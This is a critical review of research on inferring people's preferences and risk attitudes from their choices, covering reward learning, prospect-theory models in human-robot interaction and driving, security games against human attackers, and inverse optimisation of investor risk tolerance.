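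Lazzati and Metelli describe a gambler who risks a safe €50 only after earning €1,000. If a learner records only the situation and the action, the gambler seems inconsistent, so it must also record past earnings. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step game, depending on how much they had already earned. Earnings made a difference for ten of the 15. The group was small and the actions were hypothetical, but the result suggests that models without a memory of earnings leave something out. It doesn't establish that a utility function over total earnings is the right replacement, because earlier winnings might also change the reference point.

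Even when the reward is known, many utility functions can fit the same behaviour. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, converted here to dollars with slightly simplified utilities, someone chooses a gamble with equal chances of $0, $25, $75 and $100 over an even chance of $25 or $75. If we set the utilities u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 100, this choice shows only that u(25) + u(75) is at most 100. If u(25) is 1, for example, u(75) could be 2 or 50.

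The difference matters when the options change. Suppose the alternative to the four-way gamble is a 30 per cent chance of $100, which has an expected utility of 30. If u(75) is 2, the four-way gamble has an expected utility of (0 + 1 + 2 + 100)/4 ≈ 26, so the person should switch to the alternative. If u(75) is 50, it has an expected utility of about 38, so they should stay with the four-way gamble. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the same ambiguity can also spoil an attempt to imitate the person, because behaviour that is nearly ideal under one compatible utility function can be much worse under another.

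Observing the person in several environments helps. For instance, the learner could watch them choose between $75 for sure and a chance p of $100. If u(75) is 2, they will take the gamble when p exceeds 2 per cent, and if it is 50, only when p exceeds 50 per cent. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the utility function is uniquely determined if the learner sees all of the person's best plans for every possible set of rewards and probabilities. No real learner will see that much, but a few well-chosen environments can rule out many candidate utility functions. The environments must involve chance, because when every action has a guaranteed result, anyone who prefers more to less will choose the highest total, whatever their attitude to risk.

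The theorem also assumes that the person doesn't distort probabilities. If they do, the value of p at which they switch gives the weight w(p) instead of p, and the ambiguity of the $35.36 example comes back. A learner that applied this method to someone who underweights a 50 per cent chance would infer a curved utility, even if the person valued every dollar equally. Lazzati and Metelli leave learning the reward and the utility together to future work. Singh and colleagues tried to infer costs and a risk envelope together, and found situations in which no amount of data could separate them.

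### Separating bias from experience

A person's beliefs about probabilities often come from experience, and a bias can distort that experience. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, while an AI system sees the choices but not the results.

Suppose a user recognises every success but mistakes half of the failures for successes. An option that works 40 per cent of the time then seems to work 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70 per cent of the time. If an unbiased user has an option that actually works 70 per cent of the time, and both users start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule, their choices will follow the same pattern. Biechy and colleagues prove that a test based on the choices alone cannot tell such users apart and will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of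 them. However, a system that knew the option works only 40 per cent of the time could rule out the unbiased user.

Confirmation bias differs because it depends on what the user already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the more confident a user is in an option, the less likely they are to notice when it fails. Such a user can keep choosing an inferior option forever, and a learner that assumed the user's beliefs were accurate would infer that they like it.

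The system can detect a strong confirmation bias by making the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user loses confidence in the option and switches to another, while a strongly biased user keeps choosing it. If the user was confident enough beforehand and the series of failures is long enough, the system can infer from their next choice whether they have the bias, with as small a chance of error as it requires.

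The proof shows that changing someone's experience can settle a question that watching them may not. But the intervention is hard to recommend for an actual assistant, because it takes successes away from the person the assistant is supposed to help and, in the main version, forces them to keep choosing the failing option. The result also depends on users following a specific rule for learning and choosing. And an assistant can't use forced failures to detect a bias toward overlooking some successes, because a user with that bias sees failures as clearly as anyone else. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether observation alone could identify confirmation bias.

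### Acting when several explanations remain

When further tests are impossible or impractical, the learner can at least avoid relying on a single explanation. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward among those that fit the data and act as if it were true. They propose choosing the action whose worst-case loss, across all the rewards that fit, is smallest.

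The same idea applies to the person who values an even chance of $100 at $35.36. Under the two explanations, a 10 per cent chance of $100 is worth either $3.16 or $19.76 to them. If the learner estimates the midpoint, $11.46, it can't be wrong by more than $8.30, whereas adopting either explanation risks an error of $16.60. Neither explanation predicts $11.46, and Lazzati and Metelli show that the safest reward to infer may likewise not fit the data. The learner can also use the worst-case error to judge whether it knows enough for the task or should ask another question.

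This protection depends on the list of candidates being short and reasonable. If it included everything that Armstrong and Mindermann allow, the learner would also have to guard against the possibility that the person hates money, and no estimate would be safe.

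## Do robots work better with people when they model attitudes to risk?

A robot that shares a task with someone may only need to predict what that person will do, without working out why. Kwon and colleagues used CPT to make such predictions. Their robot already has the value of each outcome to the person, in points or dollars, so it doesn't need to infer a reward.

### Planning around a predicted action

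At each decision, the robot goes through four steps:

1. For every action the person could take, it lists the possible outcomes with their probabilities and rewards.
2. It calculates the CPT value of each action. Kwon and colleagues rescale the decision weights to add up to one, which makes a difference only if an action can bring both gains and losses.
3. It turns these values into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula.
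4. It picks the robot action with the highest expected reward for the robot, given those probabilities.

Suppose a self-driving car gains 1 by turning left immediately, but loses 20 if the oncoming driver doesn't stop. Turning is better than waiting only if the car is more than about 95 per cent sure that the driver will stop.

In longer tasks, the outcomes of an action are the situations it leads to. The robot calculates the value of each situation with the ordinary Bellman update, then applies CPT to those values. The model therefore treats people as biased about the immediate gamble but accurate about all later ones.

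These studies compared the CPT model with a risk-neutral Boltzmann model, whose only fitted parameter is β. The CPT model has six parameters: β, λ, and separate α and γ for gains and losses.

### Stopping at a yellow light

Kwon and colleagues first asked 30 Americans, recruited online, to imagine returning a rental car as a traffic light ahead turned yellow. Running a red light would cost them $500, and stopping would make them late, which also carried a fee. The chance of a red light was either 5 or 95 per cent. The researchers sometimes stated the chance and sometimes described what had happened to earlier drivers, for example that the light had turned red for 19 out of 380 cars. Participants answered with an eight-second limit and again without one.

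Between 55 and 80 per cent of people chose to stop in each of the eight conditions that Kwon and colleagues analysed. Stopping was the best choice when the light nearly always turned red, but when it rarely did, accelerating was better on average because the expected fine of $25 was less than the late fee.

The researchers scored each model by the logarithm of the divergence between the predicted and actual shares, so lower scores are better. CPT averaged −5.7 and the risk-neutral model averaged −3.3. The two models were equally accurate when stopping was the best choice, so all of CPT's advantage came from the conditions with a 5 per cent chance of a red light.

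CPT was almost certain to fit better in those conditions. The risk-neutral model can't give the worse option a probability above 50 per cent, while CPT had six adjustable parameters to match a single number, the share of choices that went to that option. The researchers also fitted each condition separately, so the same 30 people came out as risk-averse when the chance of a red light was 5 per cent and as roughly risk-neutral when it was 95 per cent. A good model of their risk attitudes should explain both results with one set of parameters.

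In a follow-up, Kwon and colleagues replaced the real answers with simulated ones in which more and more drivers accelerated towards a light that would almost certainly turn red. CPT fitted these reckless drivers well too, which the researchers took as a sign that the model's advantage isn't limited to one kind of risk. But the result also means that almost any set of answers would have favoured CPT or produced a tie.

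The reported significance levels don't help much. The researchers drew 30 sets of parameters per condition to fit each model, and their main test compares the resulting 240 draws. More draws would make the result look more certain without adding any participants.

The 1992 estimates predict some of this caution. Under them, a 5 per cent chance of losing $500 is as bad as a sure loss of about $41, so they predict that people will stop if the late fee is between $25 and $41. But even perfectly predicting what share of drivers stop might not have changed what a self-driving car should do. The car in the example above should wait if at most 80 per cent of drivers stop, and it would also wait if it thought the chance of a driver stopping was 50 per cent.

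### Which tower will the person build?

In the second task, a person and a robot arm stacked five cups into a tower. A stable tower took more effort, never fell and earned 20 points. An unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80 per cent of the time. A collapsed tower earned nothing, according to Stanford AI Lab's *modeling risky humans*, a summary of the research for a wider audience. The unstable tower was therefore worth 0.2 × 105 = 21 points on average, one more than the stable tower.

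Fifty people took part online. They were told the points and watched five videos of each tower, in which the unstable tower stayed up only once. Of the fifty, 84 per cent chose the stable tower. The log divergence was −8.7 for CPT and −1.3 for the risk-neutral model. If these are natural logarithms, a model that gave each tower a 50 per cent chance would have scored about −1.4, so CPT was compared with a model that predicted no better than chance.

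We can check whether CPT would have predicted this choice in advance. With the 1992 estimates, the stable tower has a value of

20^0.88 ≈ 14.0

and the unstable tower has a value of

w(0.2) × 105^0.88 ≈ 0.261 × 60.1 ≈ 15.7

The textbook version of CPT therefore predicts that people will choose the unstable tower, but most did not. It gives the 20 per cent chance of success a weight of 26 per cent, which outweighs the flattening of the value function. With these estimates, no value of β makes the stable tower the more likely choice.

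CPT matched the data only because Kwon and colleagues refitted its parameters. Lowering α from 0.88 to below about 0.81, which means people care less about extra points, reverses the prediction. So does raising γ from 0.61 to above about 0.85, which means they exaggerate small chances less. We can't tell which change is right from the share of people who chose each tower.

It can't even show that people were averse to risk. Suppose someone is risk-neutral but dislikes watching a tower fall as much as losing c points. The unstable tower is then worth 21 − 0.8c to them, so they will build the stable one if c is more than 1.25.

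### Ten people and a robot arm

Kwon and colleagues then brought ten members of Stanford University into the laboratory, six of whom had worked with the robot before. Each person built ten practice towers, five with a robot that used CPT and five with one that used the risk-neutral model. They then built one more tower with each robot, in varying order. The researchers measured only these last two towers.

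People built the stable tower in 75 per cent of these trials. The risk-neutral robot predicted they would build the unstable one, so it often reached for the cup the person wanted and had to change course. With the CPT robot, people finished sooner and the robot arm travelled a shorter distance, which the researchers used as a measure of safety. Participants also rated the robots on seven-point scales. The table gives the t statistic (the average difference divided by its standard error) for each main difference. The p-values, calculated here from t, are the probability of a difference at least this large in either direction if the robots were equal.

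| Advantage of the CPT robot | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter completion time | 2.89 | 0.018 |
| Shorter path of the robot arm | 2.24 | 0.052 |
| Higher rating for efficiency | 3.01 | 0.015 |
| Stronger preference for working with it | 2.09 | 0.066 |

Kwon and colleagues report the difference in path length as significant at the 5 per cent level, but by this calculation it falls just short of that level. Ratings of enjoyment, understanding and accuracy also favoured the CPT robot, but not significantly.

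This is reasonable evidence that a robot works better with people when it correctly predicts what they will do, but weak evidence for CPT in particular, because a robot that assumed everyone would build the stable tower would have moved in much the same way. The online study had already shown that most people preferred that tower. Including such a robot in the comparison would have shown whether the model of risk added anything.

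Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the extra parameters could cause overfitting when data are scarce, though they gave both models the same amount of data. They also say that the robot has to know the rewards and probabilities the person faces, and that the main studies cover only single decisions.

### A test on choices the model had not seen

An appendix to the same paper describes a better test. Seventeen people played two maze games. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to each person's moves in one maze, then used them to predict that person's moves in the other. Each maze had two versions with the same walls but different rewards. Players could see both sets of rewards and knew there was only a 5 per cent chance that they were in the second version. They had two minutes per game.

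CPT predicted the moves in the new maze significantly better overall. This is much stronger evidence than the traffic-light result, because extra parameters don't automatically improve predictions of new choices. But the same 17 players provided the data for both fitting and testing, so the result doesn't show that the model works for new people.

The players' choices also fit the textbook pattern. Twelve of the 17 chose a 5 per cent chance of 25 points over a sure 2, although the gamble was worth only 1.25 on average. Fifteen chose a nearly certain 0.9 over a path that usually gained 1.6 but had a 5 per cent chance of losing 8.4, although that path was worth more on average. The 1992 estimates predict both choices if each is treated as a separate gamble.

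The same estimates work for the mazes but fail for the towers. This may be because the maze players could read the probabilities, while the tower builders learned them from videos or practice. People often treat rare outcomes differently when they learn the probabilities from experience.

### Drivers at a roundabout

*Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2019) applied cumulative prospect theory (CPT) to recordings of real traffic. The recordings showed 67 pairs of cars at a roundabout entrance with no stop sign, where the entering driver had to decide whether to merge ahead of a car already on the roundabout.

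Their model first uses IRL to estimate how much drivers care about speed, smoothness and distance from the other car, based on stretches of driving that involve no decision about who goes first. It then computes the best path for merging and the best path for waiting, and uses how soon each car would reach the crossing point to estimate the chance that the other driver will give way. Finally, it fits α and γ to the drivers' actual decisions.

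The CPT model predicted 95.45 per cent of decisions correctly, compared with 81.82 per cent for a simple rule based on which car would arrive first. These percentages match 21 and 18 correct out of 22, so the difference may be only three decisions. A neural network reached 97 per cent when the researchers split the recordings into one-second pieces and mixed them, which let pieces of the same encounter appear in both the training and test data. Its accuracy fell to 65 per cent when they tested it on encounters left entirely out of training.

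This model has only two parameters fitted to the decisions, so it is less flexible than the one Kwon and colleagues used. But Sun and colleagues did not compare it with an expected-utility version, which would have used the same estimates of what drivers care about without reweighting the probabilities. The simple rule ignores comfort and speed, so CPT may have beaten it for reasons unrelated to risk.

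The fitted values were α = 0.98 and γ = 0.67, so the value function was almost a straight line and the probability weighting resembled the 1992 estimate. However, the printed formula swaps the probability weights, applying the one for "the other driver gives way" to the outcome in which they don't. If the program contained the same mistake, this γ doesn't measure how drivers weight probabilities. The model also treats every outcome as a gain, so it can't measure how strongly drivers dislike losses.

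Other work on driving shows how freely researchers choose these parameters. *Adversarial Driving Behavior Generation Incorporating Human Risk Cognition for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023) uses an exponent of 0.88 for gains and losses but sets λ to 1 to stop its simulated driver from being too cautious. That choice is sensible for testing a self-driving car, but it isn't evidence of how drivers feel about losses. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) is more ambitious and tries to infer rewards, attitudes to risk and depth of reasoning from two people's interaction. Including depth of reasoning adds another unknown when the others are already hard to identify.

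Drift diffusion models are an alternative to CPT for modelling drivers. They assume that evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a decision. *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025) describes a simulator study with 58 licensed drivers and uses this approach. These models predict both the decision and how long it takes, which could matter for a car that has to react in time.

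### When the robot might push the wrong way

In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), ten people held the handle of a robot that would either help them towards a target or push them sideways. A screen showed the chance of a sideways push, from 10 to 90 per cent. Before each movement, they could relax or brace themselves. Bracing took real effort, because the push was 80 per cent as strong as the greatest force they could comfortably hold for three seconds.

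Half of the participants braced almost regardless of the odds. The researchers call this strong risk aversion, but in their fitted model the explanation is a very small penalty for bracing. Success is worth 1 and failure −1, and the estimated penalty for these five people was 0.01, the lowest the program allowed. With that penalty, a risk-neutral person would also brace whenever the chance of a push was above 0.5 per cent. One participant said they cared only about succeeding and didn't mind the effort, which describes what they wanted rather than how they judged risk.

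The other five braced more often as a push became more likely. At a 10 per cent chance they typically braced less than 10 per cent of the time, and Lin and colleagues conclude that they underestimated small risks. That doesn't follow, because the five people's fitted costs were between 1.14 and 1.55, and with those costs someone who judged the odds correctly would only start to brace at a chance of 57 to 78 per cent. Lin and colleagues also describe their results as broadly consistent with CPT, but underestimating small risks would be the opposite of the usual CPT pattern.

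CPT fitted the choices about as well as an ordinary two-parameter logistic regression with no theory of risk. The estimates of probability weighting also changed considerably when the fitting program started from different values. Lin and colleagues accept that the study can't show CPT to be the best model for this kind of task.

### Partners whose attitude the robot doesn't know

Because people differ so much, a robot may need to work out its partner's attitude to risk during the task. In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang (2025) built a program that does this using CPT. In simulations, it coordinated better with risk-sensitive partners than a program that assumed they were rational, and they expect the method to work with real people too.

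Tung and colleagues simulated a robot that moved among pedestrians and also had to learn the reward. Each action had 50 possible results. One learner assumed expected utility, while the other estimated the reward and the CPT parameters together.

When the simulated users followed CPT, the CPT learner chose better actions in new scenes, and its choices improved steadily with more comparisons. When the users followed expected utility, the simpler learner did better, because CPT's extra parameters made learning less efficient. To choose between these models, a designer would need to know how strongly the robot's actual users depart from expected utility. Tung and colleagues have not yet tested real users.

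Their score is also only an indirect test of whether the learner separated the user's wants from the user's attitude to risk, because it measures how good the learner's chosen action is for the simulated user. A learner can infer the wrong reward and still choose the right action if an error in its CPT parameters offsets the error in the reward.

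## Do models of biased choice predict human attackers?

Kwon and colleagues' robot predicted people's choices in order to help them. In a security game, the same kind of prediction is used against the person. A defender has too few guards to protect every target, so they place the guards at random. The attacker learns each target's coverage, the probability that a guard will be there, and then picks one target. An unguarded target brings the attacker a prize, and a guarded one brings a penalty, which is a negative number:

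expected value = (1 − coverage) × prize + coverage × penalty

Researchers treat the prizes and penalties as known and try to predict the attack, so that the defender can place the guards accordingly.

### Planning for a perfect attacker

The first systems of this kind, including one at Los Angeles airport, assumed that attackers always maximise expected value. Against such an attacker, the defender benefits from shifting guards until many targets are equally attractive. Pita, John and colleagues (2012) point out in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* that the standard solution then assumes the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. The justification is that a tiny shift of guards could always make the defender's preferred target slightly more attractive, but people may not notice such a small difference.

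Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, tested whether models of biased choice predict human attackers, using people recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online job market. The study extends a 2011 conference paper, *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games*. Players saw eight gates protected by three guards, and knew each gate's coverage, prize and penalty. Each point was worth one cent.

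In one version of the game, the defence designed for a perfect attacker made each of the eight gates worth between 1.6 and 1.7 points to the player on average. The defender gained an average of 2.7 points from an attack on gate 6 but lost 4.0 from an attack on gate 8. The defence relied on people choosing gate 6, but only 23 per cent did. Another 36 per cent chose gate 8, where the prize was only 2 points but a guard was present just 7 per cent of the time.

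The table compares four defences in this version. The averages follow from the coverages, payoffs and choices that Yang and colleagues report.

| What the defence assumes | Coverage of gate 8 | Players who attacked gate 8 | Defender's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect attacker | 7% | 36% | −1.59 |
| Prospect theory, 1992 estimates | 28% | 2% | −0.76 |
| Nothing: all gates about equally bad for the defender | 32% | 0% | −0.55 |
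| The Boltzmann model | 18% | 6% | +0.21 |

Here, the defender did better with no model of the attacker than with either of the first two models. The defence based on prospect theory protected gate 8 but left gate 1 at 39 per cent coverage. Almost a quarter of the players attacked gate 1, and the defender lost an average of 4.1 points from these attacks.

### Three models of the attacker

Prospect theory replaces the expected value of a target with

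w(1 − coverage) × v(prize) + w(coverage) × v(penalty)

Yang and colleagues' basic model assumes that every attacker chooses the target with the highest value. Their second model, quantal response, is the Boltzmann model applied to expected value.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the Boltzmann formula but dropped expected value. Their model, called subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), gives each piece of information its own weight:

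P(attack) ∝ exp(a × coverage + b × prize + c × penalty)

From 33 people who played ten games, they estimated a = −9.85, b = 0.37 and c = 0.15.

These models can disagree completely. Suppose one guard divides their time between two gates:

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30% | 70% |
| Prize | 4 | 8 |
| Penalty | −6 | −2 |
| Expected value | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prospect theory value | −1.6 | −0.3 |
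| SUQR score | −2.4 | −4.2 |

Quantal response predicts an even split at any β. Prospect theory, with the values that Yang and colleagues took from earlier experiments (α = 0.88, λ = 2.25 and γ = 0.64), predicts that everyone attacks gate B, because it gives heavy weight to the possible loss of 6 at gate A. SUQR predicts that 87 per cent attack gate A, because the extra coverage at gate B lowers that gate's score by 3.9, while its larger prize and milder penalty raise it by only 2.1. A defender would therefore move the guard towards gate B if they trusted prospect theory, but towards gate A if they trusted SUQR.

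### Quantal response against prospect theory

Yang and colleagues first fitted the models to the choices of 80 people playing 35 games. They then tested ten defences on each of seven sets of payoffs, with 80 to 91 new players for every combination.

The quantal response defences did best overall. They beat the defence for a perfect attacker in six of the seven sets and the defence based on the 1992 estimates in all seven, counting only differences significant at the 10 per cent level. They also beat COBRA, the previous leader, in five sets. COBRA allows for attackers who anchor when judging the coverage and who settle for a nearly optimal target.

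Refitting prospect theory to the players' own choices hardly helped, and the refitted defence still lost significantly in six sets. By the new estimates, these players weighed losses less than equal gains for stakes above about 7 points, even though the fitted loss aversion was 2.2, almost exactly the 1992 value. The exponent was 1.0 for gains but only 0.6 for losses, so a gain of 10 had a value of 10 and a loss of 10 had a value of −8.8.

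Prospect theory lost partly because the model assumed that attackers never err. When Yang and colleagues built a defence that also guarded against attacks on targets with nearly the highest prospect theory value, it lost significantly in only four sets. But random error can't fully explain the defeat, because the target that prospect theory ranked first attracted 29 per cent of attacks, while the one with the highest expected value attracted 33 per cent. Kwon and colleagues later put prospect theory values into the Boltzmann formula. Yang and colleagues did not, though it would have been a fairer test of the bias itself.

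Players did depart from expected value in one regular way. They favoured the gate with the least coverage, and a model that multiplied the odds of an attack on that gate by about 2.2 predicted choices slightly better. In tests on four more sets of payoffs, a defence based on this model did significantly better in the two where there was a large penalty for losing the gate that the ordinary quantal response defence covered least. It made no clear difference in the other two.

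### Defending without a model of the attacker

Pita and colleagues doubted that a defender could ever know enough about attackers to model them. Their method, MATCH, limits how much the defender loses when an attacker doesn't choose his best target. Compared with the outcome at that target, the defender may lose at most k times as much as the attacker does. In the eight-gate example, switching from gate 6 to gate 8 barely reduced the attacker's payoff but reduced the defender's by 6.7 points. With k = 1, MATCH would not allow such a defence.

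In tests with 363 people and 104 sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better than quantal response in 44 sets and significantly worse in six. Quantal response also described the players poorly, as a statistical test rejected its predicted distribution of attacks in 83 of the 100 sets that Pita and colleagues newly selected.

They then refitted β separately for 15 of the sets in which MATCH had performed better, and the estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. MATCH remained significantly better in eight of these sets, and the other seven showed no clear difference. Because of how they were selected, these sets were hard cases for quantal response, but the spread in β matters for reward learning in general. A learner that estimates how reliably someone chooses in one situation and uses that estimate in another may badly misjudge how much their choices reveal.

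### Weighing coverage separately

With SUQR, modelling regained its lead. SUQR's predicted distribution passed the statistical test on 51 per cent of the 100 sets that Pita and colleagues had used, compared with 8 per cent for quantal response. Adding the defender's own payoffs to the formula gave no improvement.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared defences on 22 new sets of payoffs. The table shows how many the SUQR defence won or lost at the 5 per cent significance level:

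| Attackers | Opposing defence | SUQR won | No clear difference | SUQR lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online players, 8 targets | MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online players, 8 targets | MATCH with SUQR's scores and a tuned k | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| 27 intelligence experts, 8 targets | Defence for a perfect attacker | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| 27 intelligence experts, 8 targets | MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online players, 24 targets, old weights | MATCH | 8 | 11 | 3 |
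| Online players, 24 targets, refitted weights | MATCH | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. They chose somewhat more reliably than the online players (β of 0.91 versus 0.77) but were still far from perfect attackers. They were also only stand-ins for real attackers, and the SUQR defence they faced used weights from online players.

In the second row, MATCH used the same scores as SUQR and a better k, and the two methods were nearly equal. Much of SUQR's advantage therefore came from the scores and the choice of k. A good description of what attracts people to a target seems to matter more than whether the defender then treats their choices as random or guards against the worst case.

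### What does the weight on coverage measure?

The three weights do not necessarily show what attackers care about. Under SUQR, 2.7 more points of prize offset a ten-percentage-point rise in coverage, whatever the gate's prize and penalty. Under expected value, a gate with a prize of 2 and a penalty of −3 would need only 0.6 more points of prize to offset a rise in coverage from 7 to 17 per cent.

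Three different causes can produce the same large weight. People might overestimate their chance of meeting a guard, which is an error, or they might hate being caught for reasons other than the lost points, which is a preference. They might also just look for the emptiest gate because working out eight expected values is tedious, and this may be a sensible way to save effort. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may follow simple rules.

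Some of the formula's consequences also make little sense if it is meant to describe what the players want. Changing the penalty from −1 to −10 cuts the odds of an attack to about a quarter, even at a gate that is never guarded, where the penalty can't occur. SUQR can still predict attacks well because few gates in the games had so little coverage. But a program that used the fitted weights to advise the players would give them poor advice.

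### Poachers who seem to like rangers

The weights caused more obvious problems in a repeated game. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) had online players set snares in a simulated park of 25 cells with nine rangers. They recruited a new group for each combination of model and animal distribution. About 38 people per group completed all five rounds, which took just over two weeks on average. After each round, the researchers refitted the model to the attacks and repositioned the rangers.

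Fitting SUQR to 48 players' first-round choices gave a weight of +2.9 on coverage and −0.19 on the prize. These weights imply that the players, acting as poachers, preferred cells with more rangers and smaller prizes, but they actually avoided the cells with the most rangers and attacked those with moderate or low coverage.

The first-round defence was designed to limit the worst loss, so it tended to put more rangers where there were more animals. This probably made it hard to tell whether players were responding to the animals or the rangers. A defender who trusted the weights would have made things worse. Kar and colleagues prove that if attackers prefer cells with more ranger coverage, the best plan is to guard the same cells every time, which leaves the others permanently open.

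They fixed the model by passing coverage through a weighting curve before applying the weight, after which the weight on coverage turned negative. With one set of fitted values, 20 per cent coverage counts as 12 per cent and 80 per cent as 92 per cent, the reverse of the usual CPT pattern. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* also found a pattern that contradicts prospect theory, although combining prospect theory with SUQR improved its predictions.

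Kar and colleagues interpret the curve as a distortion of probability. But in their formula the curve multiplies a fixed weight, not the size of the penalty, so the same numbers would also fit someone who judges every probability correctly and whose dislike of rangers grows slowly at first and then steeply. Better predictions of attacks don't solve this, which is the identifiability problem again.

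The players' behaviour also changed with experience. On average, 75 per cent of those who had succeeded attacked a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52 per cent of those who had failed. Kar and colleagues' model, SHARP, adjusts each cell's appeal according to past successes and failures, and relies less on this adjustment in early rounds, when players have faced few levels of coverage. In the second round with one distribution of animals, SHARP scored −0.10 for the defender, while the worst-case defence scored −0.18 and SUQR with the weighting curve scored −5.26. SHARP outperformed the other models in every round after the first.

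### Snares that nobody finds

In the game, the researchers saw every attack. In a real park, rangers find snares mainly where they patrol, which can create the same false impression that attackers are drawn to rangers. Suppose poachers set 100 snares in each of two areas, and rangers find 60 in the area they patrol heavily and 20 in the other. A learner that treated these finds as a complete record would infer that poachers prefer the heavily patrolled area by three to one.

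Suppose rangers find 60 per cent of the snares in one area and 20 per cent in the other. If these rates were known, the learner could divide the number of snares found in each area by its rate and recover the equal numbers. But the rates are usually unknown too, and they can't be estimated from more patrol reports of the same kind. So the observation model has to describe how rangers find snares as well as how poachers choose where to set them.

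This affects PAWS, a program meant to plan patrols against poaching in actual parks. PAWS originally used a version of SUQR that estimates separate weights for each attack. In Kar and colleagues' online game, that version with the weighting curve added did worst of all the models they tested. Online players who lose a few cents are a poor guide to how the model would do against poachers, but the result gives no reason to trust that its weights describe poachers accurately.

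### Triggering biases in hackers

Newer work on computer security tries to provoke attackers' biases as well as predict them. *ReSCIND* (2024), from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sets out a programme in which defenders would intensify and manipulate attackers' biases to slow the attackers down.

The teams in the programme need sensors, which estimate from someone's behaviour how prone they are to a bias, and triggers, which bring the bias out. IARPA (2025) gives two hypotheses for one team's experiment: that the new sensors agree with established measures, and that the triggers have at least a medium effect. Another team ran online hacking games between March and May 2025 that took each participant 11 hours. IARPA lists anchoring, confirmation bias and loss aversion among the games' targets. GrammaTech's *The Cyberpsychology of Hackers* describes a third team's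 work on overconfidence and on aversion to loss or detection.

Charles River Analytics, a contractor in the programme, reports that in each of its studies it could identify people susceptible to a bias and change how they attacked. It says the most effective studies dealt with loss aversion and representativeness, the habit of judging something by how closely it resembles a typical case. The company is assessing its own work, so this is weaker evidence than the security games, where researchers measured how competing defences scored against human players.

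A trigger may work reliably, but not through the bias it is named after. Suppose a hacker already has access to a network worth 10 to them. They can try for a second one, also worth 10, with a 40 per cent chance of detection, in which case they lose the first and gain nothing. The expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If a fake alarm makes them stop, they may weigh losses more than 1.5 times as much as gains. Or they may have taken the alarm as a sign that the chance of detection is now above 50 per cent, which would be a reasonable response to misleading evidence. Or they may dislike not knowing the odds, as people do when betting on Ellsberg's urn.

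The defender gets the same benefit in every case. To test whether loss aversion was the cause, an experimenter would have to tell the hackers the chance of detection and keep it fixed. The experimenter could then describe the same final outcomes to one group as access they might lose and to another as access they might gain.

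## What do portfolio choices reveal about an investor's risk tolerance?

Unlike players in the security games, investors can't see the odds and payoffs of every option, and someone who studies their accounts doesn't know what odds they had in mind. But the money is real, and the record may cover many years.

Automated investment services (robo-advisers) need an estimate of each client's risk tolerance to choose a portfolio. Most get it from an online questionnaire, but several researchers have proposed inferring it from the portfolios people choose.

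### From a portfolio to a number

Researchers who infer risk tolerance from portfolios mainly use inverse optimisation, a close relative of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It assumes that a portfolio is the best solution to a problem of known form, and finds the parameters, such as risk tolerance, that would make it so.

The problem usually comes from Harry Markowitz's 1952 theory, in which investors want a high expected return and a low variance. Suppose someone divides their money between stocks and a safe account. Let s be the share in stocks, m the expected return of stocks above that of the safe account, v the variance of stock returns, and κ the investor's risk aversion. The investor chooses s to maximise

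s × m − (κ/2) × s² × v

At the best share, a small change in s makes no difference, so m − κ × s × v = 0. This gives

s = m / (κ × v)

Suppose stocks have an expected excess return of 5 per cent and a volatility (standard deviation) of 20 per cent, so the variance is 0.04. Someone with 60 per cent in stocks then has a κ of 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.04) ≈ 2.08. If volatility rose to 25 per cent, the same person should reduce their share in stocks to 38 per cent.

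But this calculation assumes that the investor expected 5 per cent. If they expected only 3 per cent, the same portfolio implies a κ of 1.25. The difference matters once their expectations change. If they came to expect 4 per cent, they would hold 48 per cent in stocks if they had originally expected 5 per cent, and 80 per cent if they had originally expected 3 per cent.

Extreme portfolios reveal less. If an investor who can't borrow puts everything into stocks and expects 5 per cent, we learn only that κ is at most 1.25. No value of κ fits an investor who expects stocks to beat the safe account but holds none, because the formula then always gives a share above zero.

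### Learning from successive portfolios

Yu, Wang and Dong (2020), in *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization*, estimate risk tolerance, which is 1/κ, and update the estimate each time they see a new portfolio. The new estimate is the one that minimises

½ × (new estimate − old estimate)² + weight × (observed portfolio − best portfolio under the new estimate)²

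Suppose the old estimate is 0.40, which predicts that the investor will hold 50 per cent in stocks. The investor actually holds 60 per cent, which an estimate of 0.48 would fit exactly. With a weight of 1, the new estimate is 0.46. The weight falls with the square root of the number of portfolios seen, so later observations move the estimate less.

The method assumes that investors expect each asset to earn its past average return. If an investor expects different returns, the estimate of their risk tolerance will be wrong.

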